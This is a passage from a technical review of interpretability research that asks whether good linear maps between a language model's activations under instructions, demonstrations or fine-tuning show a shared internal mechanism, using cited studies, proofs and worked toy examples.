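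The results count against what they call the strong hypothesis, that demonstrations imitate fine-tuning of the whole model layer by layer, but leave open a weaker one, that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on a small internal model, such as a linear regression. The evidence for the weaker hypothesis comes mostly from transformers trained on such problems, like those of Akyürek and colleagues. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this evidence doesn't carry over to ordinary language models. For instance, one hand-built construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the matrices in LLaMA-7B are much less sparse.

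Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning and gradient descent directly in LLaMA-7B. They found that the two differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The difference in order sensitivity decisively rules out only gradient descent that averages over all examples at once, because training on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, also depends on order. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as prominent, and develops a related account in which the prompt acts as an implicit change to the weights.

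*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives another reason to doubt the comparison with gradient descent. In the simplest construction, one step of gradient descent from zero weights predicts η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), where η is the learning rate, so examples whose inputs resemble the query count most. The attention heads the paper studies instead attend more to examples that make the task clear. For the past tense, "make: made" is informative, while "let: let" could also be an example of copying the word. When three of ten demonstrations were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention on demonstrations if the examples could not exchange information, and 61% if they could.

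### A reconstruction with two null baselines

The same paper contains a linear fit with much better controls. It concerns function vectors, which here are the summed outputs of selected attention heads at the last token of a few-shot prompt. The researchers asked whether the vector for a whole prompt is a weighted sum of contributions from its examples. To isolate example i, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then fitted

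v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

with the same weights for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 entries, but the fit has only three, five or ten weights, depending on the number of examples. Overfitting is therefore much less of a concern than with a full matrix. The mean cosine between the real and reconstructed vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean R-squared at least 0.875.

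They tested the fit against two null baselines:

| Fit | Cosine | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | at least 0.925 | at least 0.875 |
| Example vectors from other prompts | often 0.80–0.85 | often 0.70–0.80 |
| Coordinates reordered, with random sign changes | near 0 | near 0, often negative |

Reordering the coordinates preserves the lengths of the example vectors and the angles between them, so this baseline's failure shows that lengths and angles alone don't explain the fit. But the baseline is easy to beat, because two vectors from the same heads are likely to point in similar directions anyway.

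The mismatched baseline, which corresponds to shuffled pairs, is much more informative, and it scored surprisingly well. The researchers suggest that prompts share part of their task representation, so examples from one prompt can partly reconstruct another prompt's vector. If R-squared had measured only the differences between prompts for the same task, mismatched examples would have scored about 0. On a scale where the mismatched fit scores 0, an R-squared of 0.875 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the true examples matter, but less than they appear to from the original score.

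The researchers also tested the reconstruction inside the model by adding it to the activations for a bare query. They compared the resulting accuracy with that from the original function vector, using the best layer and strength for each. The reconstruction recovered most of the effect. In a smaller test with 20 examples, its accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.12 times that of the original vector. The highest ratio came from naming capitals in Gemma-2-9B, where R-squared was the lowest in that test, at 0.69, so R-squared is an imperfect guide to what the vector does.

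This is evidence for claim 2, that one set of activations is a linear function of another, and for a limited form of claim 3, that the reconstructed vector affects later layers much as the real one does. An injection test with mismatched examples would strengthen the support for claim 3. Such a test matters because function vectors averaged over many prompts also work on new queries, so a reconstruction that captured only the task average might do nearly as well.

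The experiment doesn't test claim 4, that the same components produce the effect, because the researchers chose one set of heads and used it on both sides of the fit. Both sides also come from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test whether an instruction would produce the same vector.

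## What studies have found when prompts are compared this way

Cheng and Kriegeskorte made the most detailed comparison of prompts using fitted maps. Their results indicate how much of a change of instruction a single map can capture, and how the model answers when it continues from a mapped activation. The results don't directly concern demonstrations, because all the prompts are instructions or questions that come before a text or an image.

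### Six kinds of prompt pair

The researchers used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). The language models read three collections of texts and the others saw three collections of images, with 1,000 to 1,920 items in each. Every collection allowed questions about two attributes, such as the emotion and topic of 1,920 short stories that combined eight emotions with eight topics. For a number dataset extending the design of Hu and colleagues, they chose questions like "Are there any prime numbers?" rather than "Is the number exactly 3?", which a model could answer just by matching characters.

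The prompt pairs fell into six groups, shown here for the stories:

| Change | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Open question to open question, new attribute | What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Yes/no to yes/no, new attribute | Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? |
| Open to yes/no, same attribute | What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? |
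| Yes/no to yes/no, same attribute | Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? |
| Unrelated to open | What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Unrelated to yes/no | What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? |

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token in every layer. They fitted the five classes of map on four fifths of the items, scored them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set.

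Changing the question altered the activations very little in early layers. For open questions about different attributes, the squared distance between the two sets of activations was 0.0001 to 0.01 times their squared size in those layers, and rose to 0.1 to 1 times at the top. The change was largest when prompt A was unrelated to the text and smallest between two yes/no questions about the same attribute.

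### What each map explains

The scores use a(x) unchanged as the baseline, which gives the mean shift full credit for the change in the average. Apart from sampling error, the shift's score is

‖b̄ − ā‖² / average of ‖b(x) − a(x)‖²,

which is the part of the squared change that is identical for every item. A high value doesn't indicate whether activations under A predict the differences between items under B. As an earlier example showed, a shift can score 0.82 on this scale for activations that are unrelated.

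The shift explained the largest share overall, dominating in early layers and remaining substantial throughout. Going from per-axis scaling to a full affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Per-axis scaling and the neural network added the least. The contributions beyond the shift came mostly from the middle and later layers and tended to peak at the end. The paper charts these shares by layer but doesn't include a table of their values.

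The shift may dominate in early layers because a(x) and b(x) vary little between items there. The last token starts out the same for every item, and attention heads take some layers to bring in information about the text. Until then, the change from a(x) to b(x) is also nearly the same for every item, so the shift accounts for nearly all of it.

OPT-2.7B relied less on the shift in early layers than Llama-3 and Qwen3 did, and more on rotation, scaling and the neural network. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that OPT spreads an instruction over many directions, while Llama-3 and Qwen3 may use a compact "instruction code". But OPT also received a different prompt format, made up of the question, the text and the word "Answer:", whereas the other two received a chat template that ends with a marker opening the model's turn. OPT's last token may therefore pick up information about the text in earlier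 layers than theirs. Running all three models on the plain format would test this.

Three features of the method affect the affine map's share. The researchers set the ridge penalty to 1 without tuning it and had at most about 1,500 training items for activations with thousands of dimensions, so a better penalty might have raised the share. Each map's share also counts only what the simpler maps left unexplained. Some test items may have been closely related to training items. The writing-style collection presents the same content in six styles, so if the researchers assigned passages to folds individually, more than 99.9% of test passages had another version of their content in the training set. The paper does not mention keeping these versions together.

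A further test used maps fitted to three paraphrases of prompt B and scored them on activations from the original wording. For Llama-3 on the emotional stories, these maps did about as well as those fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision on pictures in different artistic styles, this was true only in deeper layers. In those layers, the maps seem to capture the question's meaning and not just its wording.

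Maps also transferred between datasets, but unevenly. They transferred more robustly from writing styles to emotional stories than in the opposite direction. For LLaVA-OneVision, moving between two image collections made the shift less dominant and left more of the change unexplained, so a shift estimated on one collection is partly specific to that collection.

### One map can move each item differently

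A study of single words seems to contradict these results. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others that direct attention to something specific, such as the word's sensory properties. They subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the other five. They call the resulting displacements a vector field, and conclude that context moves each concept in its own direction and by its own amount.

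This does not conflict with a single affine map for all words. Under such a map, the displacement of x is

b(x) − a(x) = (W − I)·a(x) + c,

which varies with a(x) unless W is the identity matrix I. In the earlier example with four points, one affine map fitted exactly, yet the displacements were (2,1), (1,−1), (4,−1) and (5,1). Only a pure shift requires all displacements to be equal.

Even a pure shift would capture a good part of the movement that Hu and colleagues measured. The average squared angle between a word's displacement and the central direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, or typical angles of about 38° to 50°, compared with about 90° for unrelated directions. If all the displacements had the same length, a shift would explain the squared cosine of this angle, or roughly 40% to 60% of the squared change. This is the same quantity as the shift's score in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's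 study.

Hu and colleagues also report that the first principal component of the displacements explains only 7% to 15% of their variance, and take this as evidence that no single direction dominates. However, principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, which removes the common shift. Their analysis must have done this, because otherwise the first component would have explained at least 40%. The low figure therefore describes only the variation that remains after the common shift is removed.

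That remainder is partly systematic. The displacements of more abstract words deviated more from the central direction, with correlations between concreteness and deviation ranging from −0.21 to −0.41. The researchers also used similarities between displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict the displacements of held-out words in three other models. After they subtracted the average displacement, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction, while predictions from shuffled similarities did not. They did not fit an affine map, so it is unknown how much of the remainder one would capture. They also recorded activations at the word itself, in sentences that set no task, so their figures may not apply to the last token of a question.

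### Continuing from a mapped activation

To test claim 3, Cheng and Kriegeskorte patched mapped activations into runs on held-out items under prompt A. For comparison, they also patched in the real activations from prompt B. The model then wrote up to 50 tokens, and they used keyword lists to classify whether each answer addressed prompt B's question and whether it was correct.

The shift alone often made the model answer the new question, and each more flexible map brought its answers closer to those from the real activation. The paper's appendix gives examples from layer 22 of LLaVA-OneVision, all with "How many people are in this image?" as prompt B. The table shows the answers for three images, for which the real activation produced "two", "0" and "five".

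| Activation used | Prompt A: "Are there people in this image?" | Prompt A: "What is 2+2?" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | yes, no, yes | 4, 4, 4 |
| Shift | two, no, five | two, two, two |
| Shift, rotation and scale | two, 0, five | two, zero, five |
| Affine | two, 0, five | two, 0, five |
| Real activation from prompt B | two, 0, five | two, 0, five |

When prompt A was about people, a shift was enough to produce the right number for two of the three images. When prompt A was a sum, a shift made the model answer with a number of people, but the same number for every image. Rotation corrected this, probably because the activations under the sum already contained information about the people, in directions that later layers don't normally use for counting.

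These examples give reason to doubt that a good map implies a shared mechanism. Adding two and two does not involve counting people in a picture, yet activations from the addition prompt could be mapped well enough for the later layers to give the right count. The two runs did share information about the image. The maps did not always succeed. For another image, the real activation led to "10", as did the affine map from the question about people, but the shift and rotation gave "two".

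The researchers also used two measures to compare the arrangement of the mapped activations with the arrangement prompt B's task would call for. The first correlates the distances between activations with the distances between labels, so stories with the same emotion should be close together. The second, the silhouette score, compares each item's distance from items with the same label to its distance from the nearest group with a different label. Per-axis scaling improved both measures, and the affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement under prompt B. The neural network did slightly better.

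A shift, or a rotation with uniform scaling, can't improve either measure, because it leaves the relative distances between items unchanged. The map that explained most of the change in activations therefore did not help organise them by the new task, so explained variance is a poor guide to which part of a change matters for the task.

These two measures must describe the mapped activations themselves, because the later layers are nonlinear and a shift could change relative distances there. They also measure how well the map fits, and only the model's answers show whether the later layers can use the mapped activations.

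### Bare queries and demonstrations

One difference between zero-shot and few-shot prompts is visible without maps. As described earlier, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that the model was much less accurate at classifying queries, such as film reviews, without demonstrations than after eight of them, yet probes separated the classes almost as well without the demonstrations as with them.

In Llama-2-70B, when the prompt included demonstrations, the classes became separable in the early layers. Once separability levelled off, the activations began to align with the difference between the unembedding rows for the label words. This alignment was much weaker with bare queries. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 hardly changed separability but steadily improved alignment. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* describes a matching pattern in decoded activations. These activations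 stayed spread over many candidates for zero-shot queries, but narrowed to the possible labels in later layers when the prompt included demonstrations.

The similar probe scores don't establish that the two conditions share an early stage that separates the reviews, because each condition had its own probe. A stricter test would disable the same early heads under both prompts and check whether separability falls by the same amount. Demonstrations may also add a later stage that turns the result into a label, but a linear map could hide this difference. If the map rotated the direction that separates the reviews into the direction that separates the labels, it would itself carry out the step that was missing from the bare-query run.

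Further evidence comes from the graph-tracking experiments in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each problem assigns words, mostly names of fruits, to the points of a grid and lists a random walk between neighbouring points. A few pairs of words then show a move of two steps to the right, and the model has to apply the same move to a new word. The paper calls a prompt with one such problem "zero-shot", even though it contains these example pairs. The few-shot prompts add up to 32 solved problems before it, each with the words in different places.

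Demonstrations improved accuracy, but probes trained separately for each number of demonstrations did about equally well at recovering which points were neighbours on the grid. Probes trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations failed on activations from prompts without them. The probes use only the distances between projected activations, which stay the same when the same vector is added to every activation. The failure therefore means that demonstrations changed the directions that encode the grid and didn't just shift the mean.

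The paper also reports that the average shift was nearly perpendicular to the plane the probe used. The researchers recognise that this finding is weak on its own. In the 2,560 dimensions of the smallest model they tested, a random direction is typically about 88° from any given plane.

They then tested whether the model used the grid information. They erased the probe's directions from the activations at every layer, retrained the probe, and repeated this 20 times. Erasing these directions reduced the probability of the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and this gap was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations. The model therefore represented the grid in both conditions but relied on it more after demonstrations. The relative positions of the points changed little between conditions, so a rotation might map one set of activations onto the other well even though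 the model uses them to different degrees.

### Different geometry as evidence of different mechanisms

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared how activations are arranged under instructions, demonstrations and soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input's own token vectors. They reached the opposite conclusion, that the three work through distinct mechanisms even when they lead to similar accuracy.

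Their main measure is manifold capacity. Suppose a researcher projects the activations onto D random dimensions and tries to separate one class from the rest with a linear boundary. This usually works when D is large and fails when D is small. If D* is the value at which it starts to work, then

capacity = number of classes / D*.

With five classes, capacity is 0.1 if separating them takes 50 dimensions and 0.2 if it takes 25. A higher capacity means the classes are easier to separate.

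Kirsanov and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and 500 test sentences, each expressing one of five emotions. When they averaged activations over each sentence's tokens, demonstrations clearly increased capacity in the early and middle layers, while an instruction had little effect. At the last token, an instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 onwards, and demonstrations raised it further. Soft prompts left the early layers largely unchanged and took effect in later ones.

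Inferring different mechanisms from these profiles requires assuming that a shared mechanism would produce similar profiles. That assumption is as uncertain as the assumption that different mechanisms would make a good linear fit unlikely. Capacity measures how separable the classes are, regardless of which components separated them. The same heads could produce a higher capacity because demonstrations gave them clearer information about the task.

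The study's own results make the assumption hard to maintain. Capacity also rose with the number of demonstrations, so by the same reasoning 5 and 40 demonstrations would work through different mechanisms. Conversely, accuracy with five demonstrations ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on which ones the researchers chose, yet the best and worst runs had almost the same capacity profile.

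Much of the effect on the sentence tokens also depended little on the task. The effect was about the same when the demonstrations had wrong labels, and it was weaker but still present when they illustrated a different task. Having similar sentences in the prompt may have been enough to produce it. Kirsanov and colleagues did not disable any components or patch any activations, so they did not test whether an instruction and demonstrations depend on different parts of the model.

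Their results do support the narrower claim that the two prompts change the processing of the sentence at different layers and positions. This counts against the strictest form of claim 5, that every intermediate step is the same.

Kirsanov and colleagues found that demonstrations make the classes more separable, whereas Yang, Cho and colleagues found little difference from bare queries. This could be because they used different measures. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on all the dimensions, and its accuracy can't rise much once the classes are nearly separable. Kirsanov and colleagues measured capacity, which can keep rising as fewer dimensions are needed to separate the classes. Both groups attribute large differences in the model's accuracy mainly to how well the activations align with its output words.

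### Maps from zero-shot to few-shot activations

No published study appears to have fitted a single linear map from zero-shot to few-shot activations and reported how well it predicts held-out activations. Kwon and colleagues fitted similar maps but scored them by the accuracy of the resulting answers.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, took a different route and derived a relation for each attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it reads. Splitting this average into demonstrations and everything else gives

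u = w·u′ + b,

where u is the head's output, w is the share of its attention outside the demonstrations, u′ is its output if it ignores the demonstrations, and b is the contribution of the demonstrations. If the head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, w is 0.3.

This relation is exact, but it is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because it follows from the definition of attention and would also hold for irrelevant text or a model with random weights. The values of w and b can differ for every query. Also, u′ is not in general the head's output on the zero-shot prompt, because in a few-shot run the demonstrations have already affected the head's input through earlier layers.

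w and b varied little between queries for the same task. Xiong and colleagues averaged them over a set of queries and applied the averages while the model processed prompts without demonstrations. Across four models and eight tasks, from translation to mathematics problems, this gave the best overall accuracy of the methods they compared for replacing demonstrations with stored activations. This suggests that much of what demonstrations do to the heads is the same for different queries. But b comes from few-shot runs, so the result doesn't show that the model would produce the information in b without demonstrations. The main scores again measure task accuracy, not how closely the activations match.

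### The same method applied to fine-tuning

In *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) fitted linear maps, called "task matrices", that predict a fine-tuned model's final activation from the base model's activation at one layer for the same input. They then passed the predicted activation to the fine-tuned model's classifier. The table shows the accuracy on four of seven datasets for RoBERTa, a language model they adapted to classify sentences.

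| Dataset | Linear probe | Task matrix | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (6 classes) | 58.9% | 66.0% | 91.4% |
| HANS (2 classes) | 81.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| ATIS (18 classes) | 89.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Banking77 (77 classes) | 64.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% |

The task matrix beat the probe on all seven datasets. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that linear relationships exist between the layers of base and fine-tuned models.

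However, the map can reach these accuracies without reproducing most of the fine-tuned activation, because only the directions that the classifier reads affect the answer. Together, the task matrix and the classifier form a linear classifier of the base model's activation, so high accuracy shows that the classes are linearly readable from the base model, which is claim 1. A good probe at the same layer could in principle do as well.

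The comparison with probes also depends on the choice of layer. The researchers report the task matrix at its best layer, which for text was often early or middle, but they trained the probes only on the final layer. Training probes at those earlier layers would show how much of the task matrix's advantage comes from the matrix itself rather than from the choice of layer. On the emotion dataset, the task matrix scored 25 percentage points below the fine-tuned model even at its best layer, so it recovered only part of the gain from fine-tuning.

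## Why linearly related activations need not come from the same computation

A linear map between a model's activations under two prompts can fit well because the model reaches the same answer under both, because both prompts contain the same query, or because the model's layers change activations in a nearly linear way. None of these requires the same heads and MLPs to carry out the same steps under both prompts.

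### Equal predictions force equal final activations

Let h be the activation at the last token after the last layer and the final normalisation, and let u_y be the row of the unembedding matrix U for token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(u_y·h), so for any two tokens y and z

log p(y) − log p(z) = (u_y − u_z)·h.

If prompts A and B give every token the same probability, the left-hand side is the same under both, and therefore

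(u_y − u_z)·(h_A − h_B) = 0.

In other words, all the entries of U(h_A − h_B) are equal, so h_A − h_B is perpendicular to every difference between rows of U. If these differences span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so h_A = h_B. The best map is then the identity, and it fits perfectly whatever the earlier layers did.

A model with two dimensions and three tokens shows why. Let the unembedding rows be (2,0) for "Tokyo", (0,1) for "Kyoto" and (0,0) for "Seoul". The first coordinate of h must be half the log of p(Tokyo)/p(Seoul), and the second must be the log of p(Kyoto)/p(Seoul). Anyone who knows the three probabilities can work out h without looking inside the model. This works if the differences between rows span the space, which takes at least one more token than there are dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so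 it very probably meets this condition.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved the corresponding result for two separate networks. Each network has its own unembedding matrix, so if their predictions are equal, their final activations are equal up to an invertible linear map. The theorem holds however each network computes its final activation. The linear map would still be exact if one network looked up its answers in a table and the other calculated them.

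*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the spanning condition. It shows that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the components of their activations that affect the predictions. The remaining components can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. Likewise, for two prompts, h_A and h_B can differ freely along directions orthogonal to all the row differences.

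Their paper also covers maps between prompts, such as "All roads lead to Rome" with and without the question "What is the written language?" after it. A model has what they call relational linearity for this question if, for every text, the same affine map predicts the final activation with the question from the one without it, in the directions relevant to the answer. Provided the relation involves only components that affect predictions, either every model with the same predictions has this property or none does. A good linear fit at the final layer therefore reflects what the model predicts, and we can't use it to distinguish between two models that make those predictions by different mechanisms.

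### Predictions that are only close

Two prompts rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem's conclusion can fail even when the difference is small. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose predictions become increasingly similar while their final activations stay unrelated. They measured the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Lengthening the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the activations never rose above 0.001.

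The construction rearranges the clusters of activations and their unembedding vectors in one of the models. As the vectors grow longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the same token, so differences in the probabilities of the other tokens hardly affect the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two trained image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two was only 0.55.

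Two prompts to one model share an unembedding matrix, which rules out this construction. But they can still produce different scores for unlikely tokens while their output distributions nearly match. Suppose the scores for "Tokyo", "yen" and "London" are 12, 3 and 0 under A, and 12, 0 and 3 under B. Both prompts give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.9999, and the divergence is below 0.0004. Yet "yen" is about 20 times as likely as "London" under A, and the ratio is reversed under B, so the final activations must differ along the direction that separates those two words.

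Agreement at the last layer therefore only reflects agreement about the whole output distribution, including the probabilities of words the model would almost never produce. A researcher can test how much of a late-layer fit comes from the answer alone by predicting b(x) from the unembedding row of the correct answer instead of from a(x). If the row for "Tokyo" predicts b(x) as well as the activation under the instruction does, the map probably captures only the answer.

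Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how much log-probabilities vary, and prove that a small distance limits how dissimilar the final activations can be. For 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0001. They describe extending the result to earlier layers as an open problem.

### What both runs inherit from the query

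In the middle layers, a good fit could instead come from the shared query. Let s(x) be the activation at the position of "Japan". An attention head multiplies s(x) by a fixed matrix, scales the result by its attention weight, and adds it to the activation at the colon. If these weights are about the same for every country, and we ignore normalisation, the heads together add M_A·s(x) under A and M_B·s(x) under B, where each M is a weighted sum of the heads' matrices.

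If M_A is invertible, then

M_B·s(x) = (M_B·M_A⁻¹)·(M_A·s(x)),

so a linear map relates the two contributions exactly. M_A doesn't even have to be invertible, as long as it preserves every difference between countries that M_B preserves. Nothing in this argument requires the heads to be the same. One head could bring in the country's name under the instruction and another under the demonstrations. In the first layer s(x) is the word's embedding and is identical under both prompts. In later layers the preceding text may have changed it, and the relation becomes approximate.

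The residual stream does not make a linear relation inevitable. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that although an activation is a sum of earlier updates, adding a vector at one layer changes all the later updates in nonlinear ways. Any network's activations can be written as such a sum, even without residual connections, by giving every layer except the latest a weight of zero. A good linear fit between activations under two prompts is therefore still an empirical finding, but it can be explained without a shared mechanism.

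### How linear the layers are

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* that transformer layers are almost linear. They fitted the best linear map from each layer's activations to the next layer's and found scores close to 0.99 in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Much of the high score came from the residual stream, because each layer adds a comparatively small update to a large vector. If the update is a tenth as long as the vector and unrelated to it, the score is still 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. The scores dropped considerably when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output.

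Later measurements cover only the update. Salfati's *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) predicted each layer's update from that layer's input in Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. R-squared was 0.17 in the first layer, 0.58 in the sixteenth and 0.93 in the last. The baseline was a prediction of zero, which can inflate these scores.

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) tested linear maps only for the MLPs of three small models and scored them on held-out text against a baseline that always predicts the average. Scores ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.99, often within the same model. The second MLP scored 0.95 in GPT-2 but 0.45 in Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function, so the difference must come from training. A high overall score can also occur with a poor fit in most output dimensions. In GPT-2's third MLP, the overall score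 was 0.996 but the median over output dimensions was 0.16, because a single direction accounted for most of the variance.

A linear map with a high score may still be a poor replacement for the layer. Whipp replaced the first MLP of llama-160m with a linear map that scored 0.96, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 76. A map with a similar score in GPT-2 raised it by about 1. Whipp also found that 3,000 steps of gradient descent gave an R-squared of about 0.25 on an MLP where the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95. A researcher comparing prompts should therefore solve for the map directly, because a poor fit from gradient descent may only reflect unfinished training.

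Where layers are close to linear, they pass a linear relation between prompts on to the next layer. Suppose b = W·a before a layer, leaving out constants, and the layer acts like the matrix T_A on activations from prompt A and like T_B on those from prompt B. If T_A is invertible, the activations after the layer satisfy

b_new = (T_B·W·T_A⁻¹)·a_new.

Good fits at twenty successive layers may therefore provide little more evidence than a good fit at one. The equation also holds when T_A and T_B differ, in which case the layer did different things under the two prompts and the map accounts for the difference.

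A layer may well behave differently when the prompt changes. Salfati found that replacing only the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151. R-squared fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence. Errors accumulated, and each replacement changed the inputs to later layers, making their linear approximations less accurate. Switching from an instruction to demonstrations also changes a layer's inputs, so an approximation measured under one prompt may not hold under the other.

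### Recalling and copying the same answer

A case with two clearly different routes shows how completely a good fit can miss the mechanism. Under A, the prompt is the instruction, and the model has to recall Japan's capital from its weights. Under B, the answer is already in the prompt:

`Chile: Santiago; Japan: Tokyo; Egypt: Cairo; Japan:`

Under B, an attention head at the final colon can copy the word that came after the earlier "Japan". Suppose that MLPs under A and copying heads under B add the same vector t(x) to the residual stream, and that this vector makes the right capital the most likely next word. Each prompt also adds its own constant, say (1,0) under A and (0,4) under B.

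| Country | Answer vector t(x) | Recalled: a(x) | Copied: b(x) | b(x) − a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | (2,1) | (3,1) | (2,5) | (−1,4) |
| Chile | (−1,3) | (0,3) | (−1,7) | (−1,4) |
| Egypt | (0,−2) | (1,−2) | (0,2) | (−1,4) |

A shift of (−1,4) fits perfectly and would also fit held-out countries. It would outperform a shuffled-pairs baseline, and a probe trained under one prompt would work under the other after recentring. Patching the shifted activation into a run would have the same effect as patching in the real one. The results of all these tests depend only on the sum of t(x) and a constant, and nothing in that sum identifies the components that produced it.

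Changing the prompt distinguishes copying from recall. If the earlier entry becomes "Japan: Lima", a model that copies the entry will answer "Lima", while a model that recalls Japan's capital will answer "Tokyo".

This example is simplified, but the two routes don't have to write the same vector. If the copying heads write C·t(x) for some matrix C, an affine map still fits perfectly.

The map can even perform factual recall itself. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximates a model's retrieval of a fact, such as the instrument that Miles Davis plays, by an affine function of the activation for the subject. Where this approximation is good, the map can predict an activation that contains a country's capital from one that contains only the country. The map would then fit well even if the model had not retrieved the capital under A.

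### The same circuit with a poor fit

The same computation can also produce activations that are not linearly related. Suppose a circuit of two neurons computes the absolute value of its input. One neuron passes on positive inputs, and the other reverses the sign of negative ones. Prompt A adds 2 to the input, and prompt B adds nothing.

| Query value | Input under A | Output under A | Input under B | Output under B |
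|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons are active for some queries under each prompt, and they follow the same rule throughout. But if the recorded activation contains only the output, the best affine map from A to B has an R-squared of 0.09. The first two queries have the same output under A but different outputs under B, so no function of the A outputs, linear or not, could predict the B outputs perfectly. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism, particularly when the activations are recorded just after a nonlinear step.

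### The clock and the pizza

Work on modular addition tests the same question in trained networks. Modular addition adds numbers as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour dial. Networks that learn it typically represent the numbers as points on circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways of computing the sum from these points. Let α and β be the angles of the two numbers on a circle.

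The "clock" algorithm multiplies coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For 9 and 5, at 270° and 150°, the average lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 on the dial. The average's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, so the signal is weaker when the numbers are far apart on the dial. For opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, the average is the centre, which has no direction. The network then has to use other circles, on which it arranges the numbers differently.

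Both algorithms start from the same circle and lead to the same answers, so linear maps would fit well at both ends. They would fit fairly well in between too. In idealised form, the clock's result is the point at angle α + β on a circle of radius 1, and the pizza's is the same point multiplied by |cos((α − β)/2)|. With many numbers on the circle and all pairs equally likely, this factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2. The best linear map from one result to the other therefore has an R-squared of

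(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81.

One algorithm multiplies and the other averages, yet the linear fit between them has an R-squared of 0.81, which would look like strong support for a shared mechanism in most comparisons of prompts.

Researchers dispute whether trained networks divide into these two types. Zhong and colleagues associated the pizza with networks whose attention is fixed to weigh both numbers equally, and the clock with networks that learn their attention. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Neural Circuits for Modular Addition*, argue that both kinds of network use one algorithm. They analysed all the neurons that contribute to a circle together rather than one at a time, and found equivalent geometry across hundreds of circuits. If they are right, the two formulas still differ, but the trained networks are not an example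 of that difference. A claim that two prompts share an algorithm likewise needs to specify which differences between neurons count as differences in algorithm.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

Another theoretical result might seem to guarantee a simple relation between prompts. *Learning without training* proves that, for one query, the effect of earlier text on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the MLP's weights. Let z be the attention output with the text, z₀ the output without it, and V the MLP's first weight matrix. Define

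ΔV = V(z − z₀)z₀ᵀ / ‖z₀‖².

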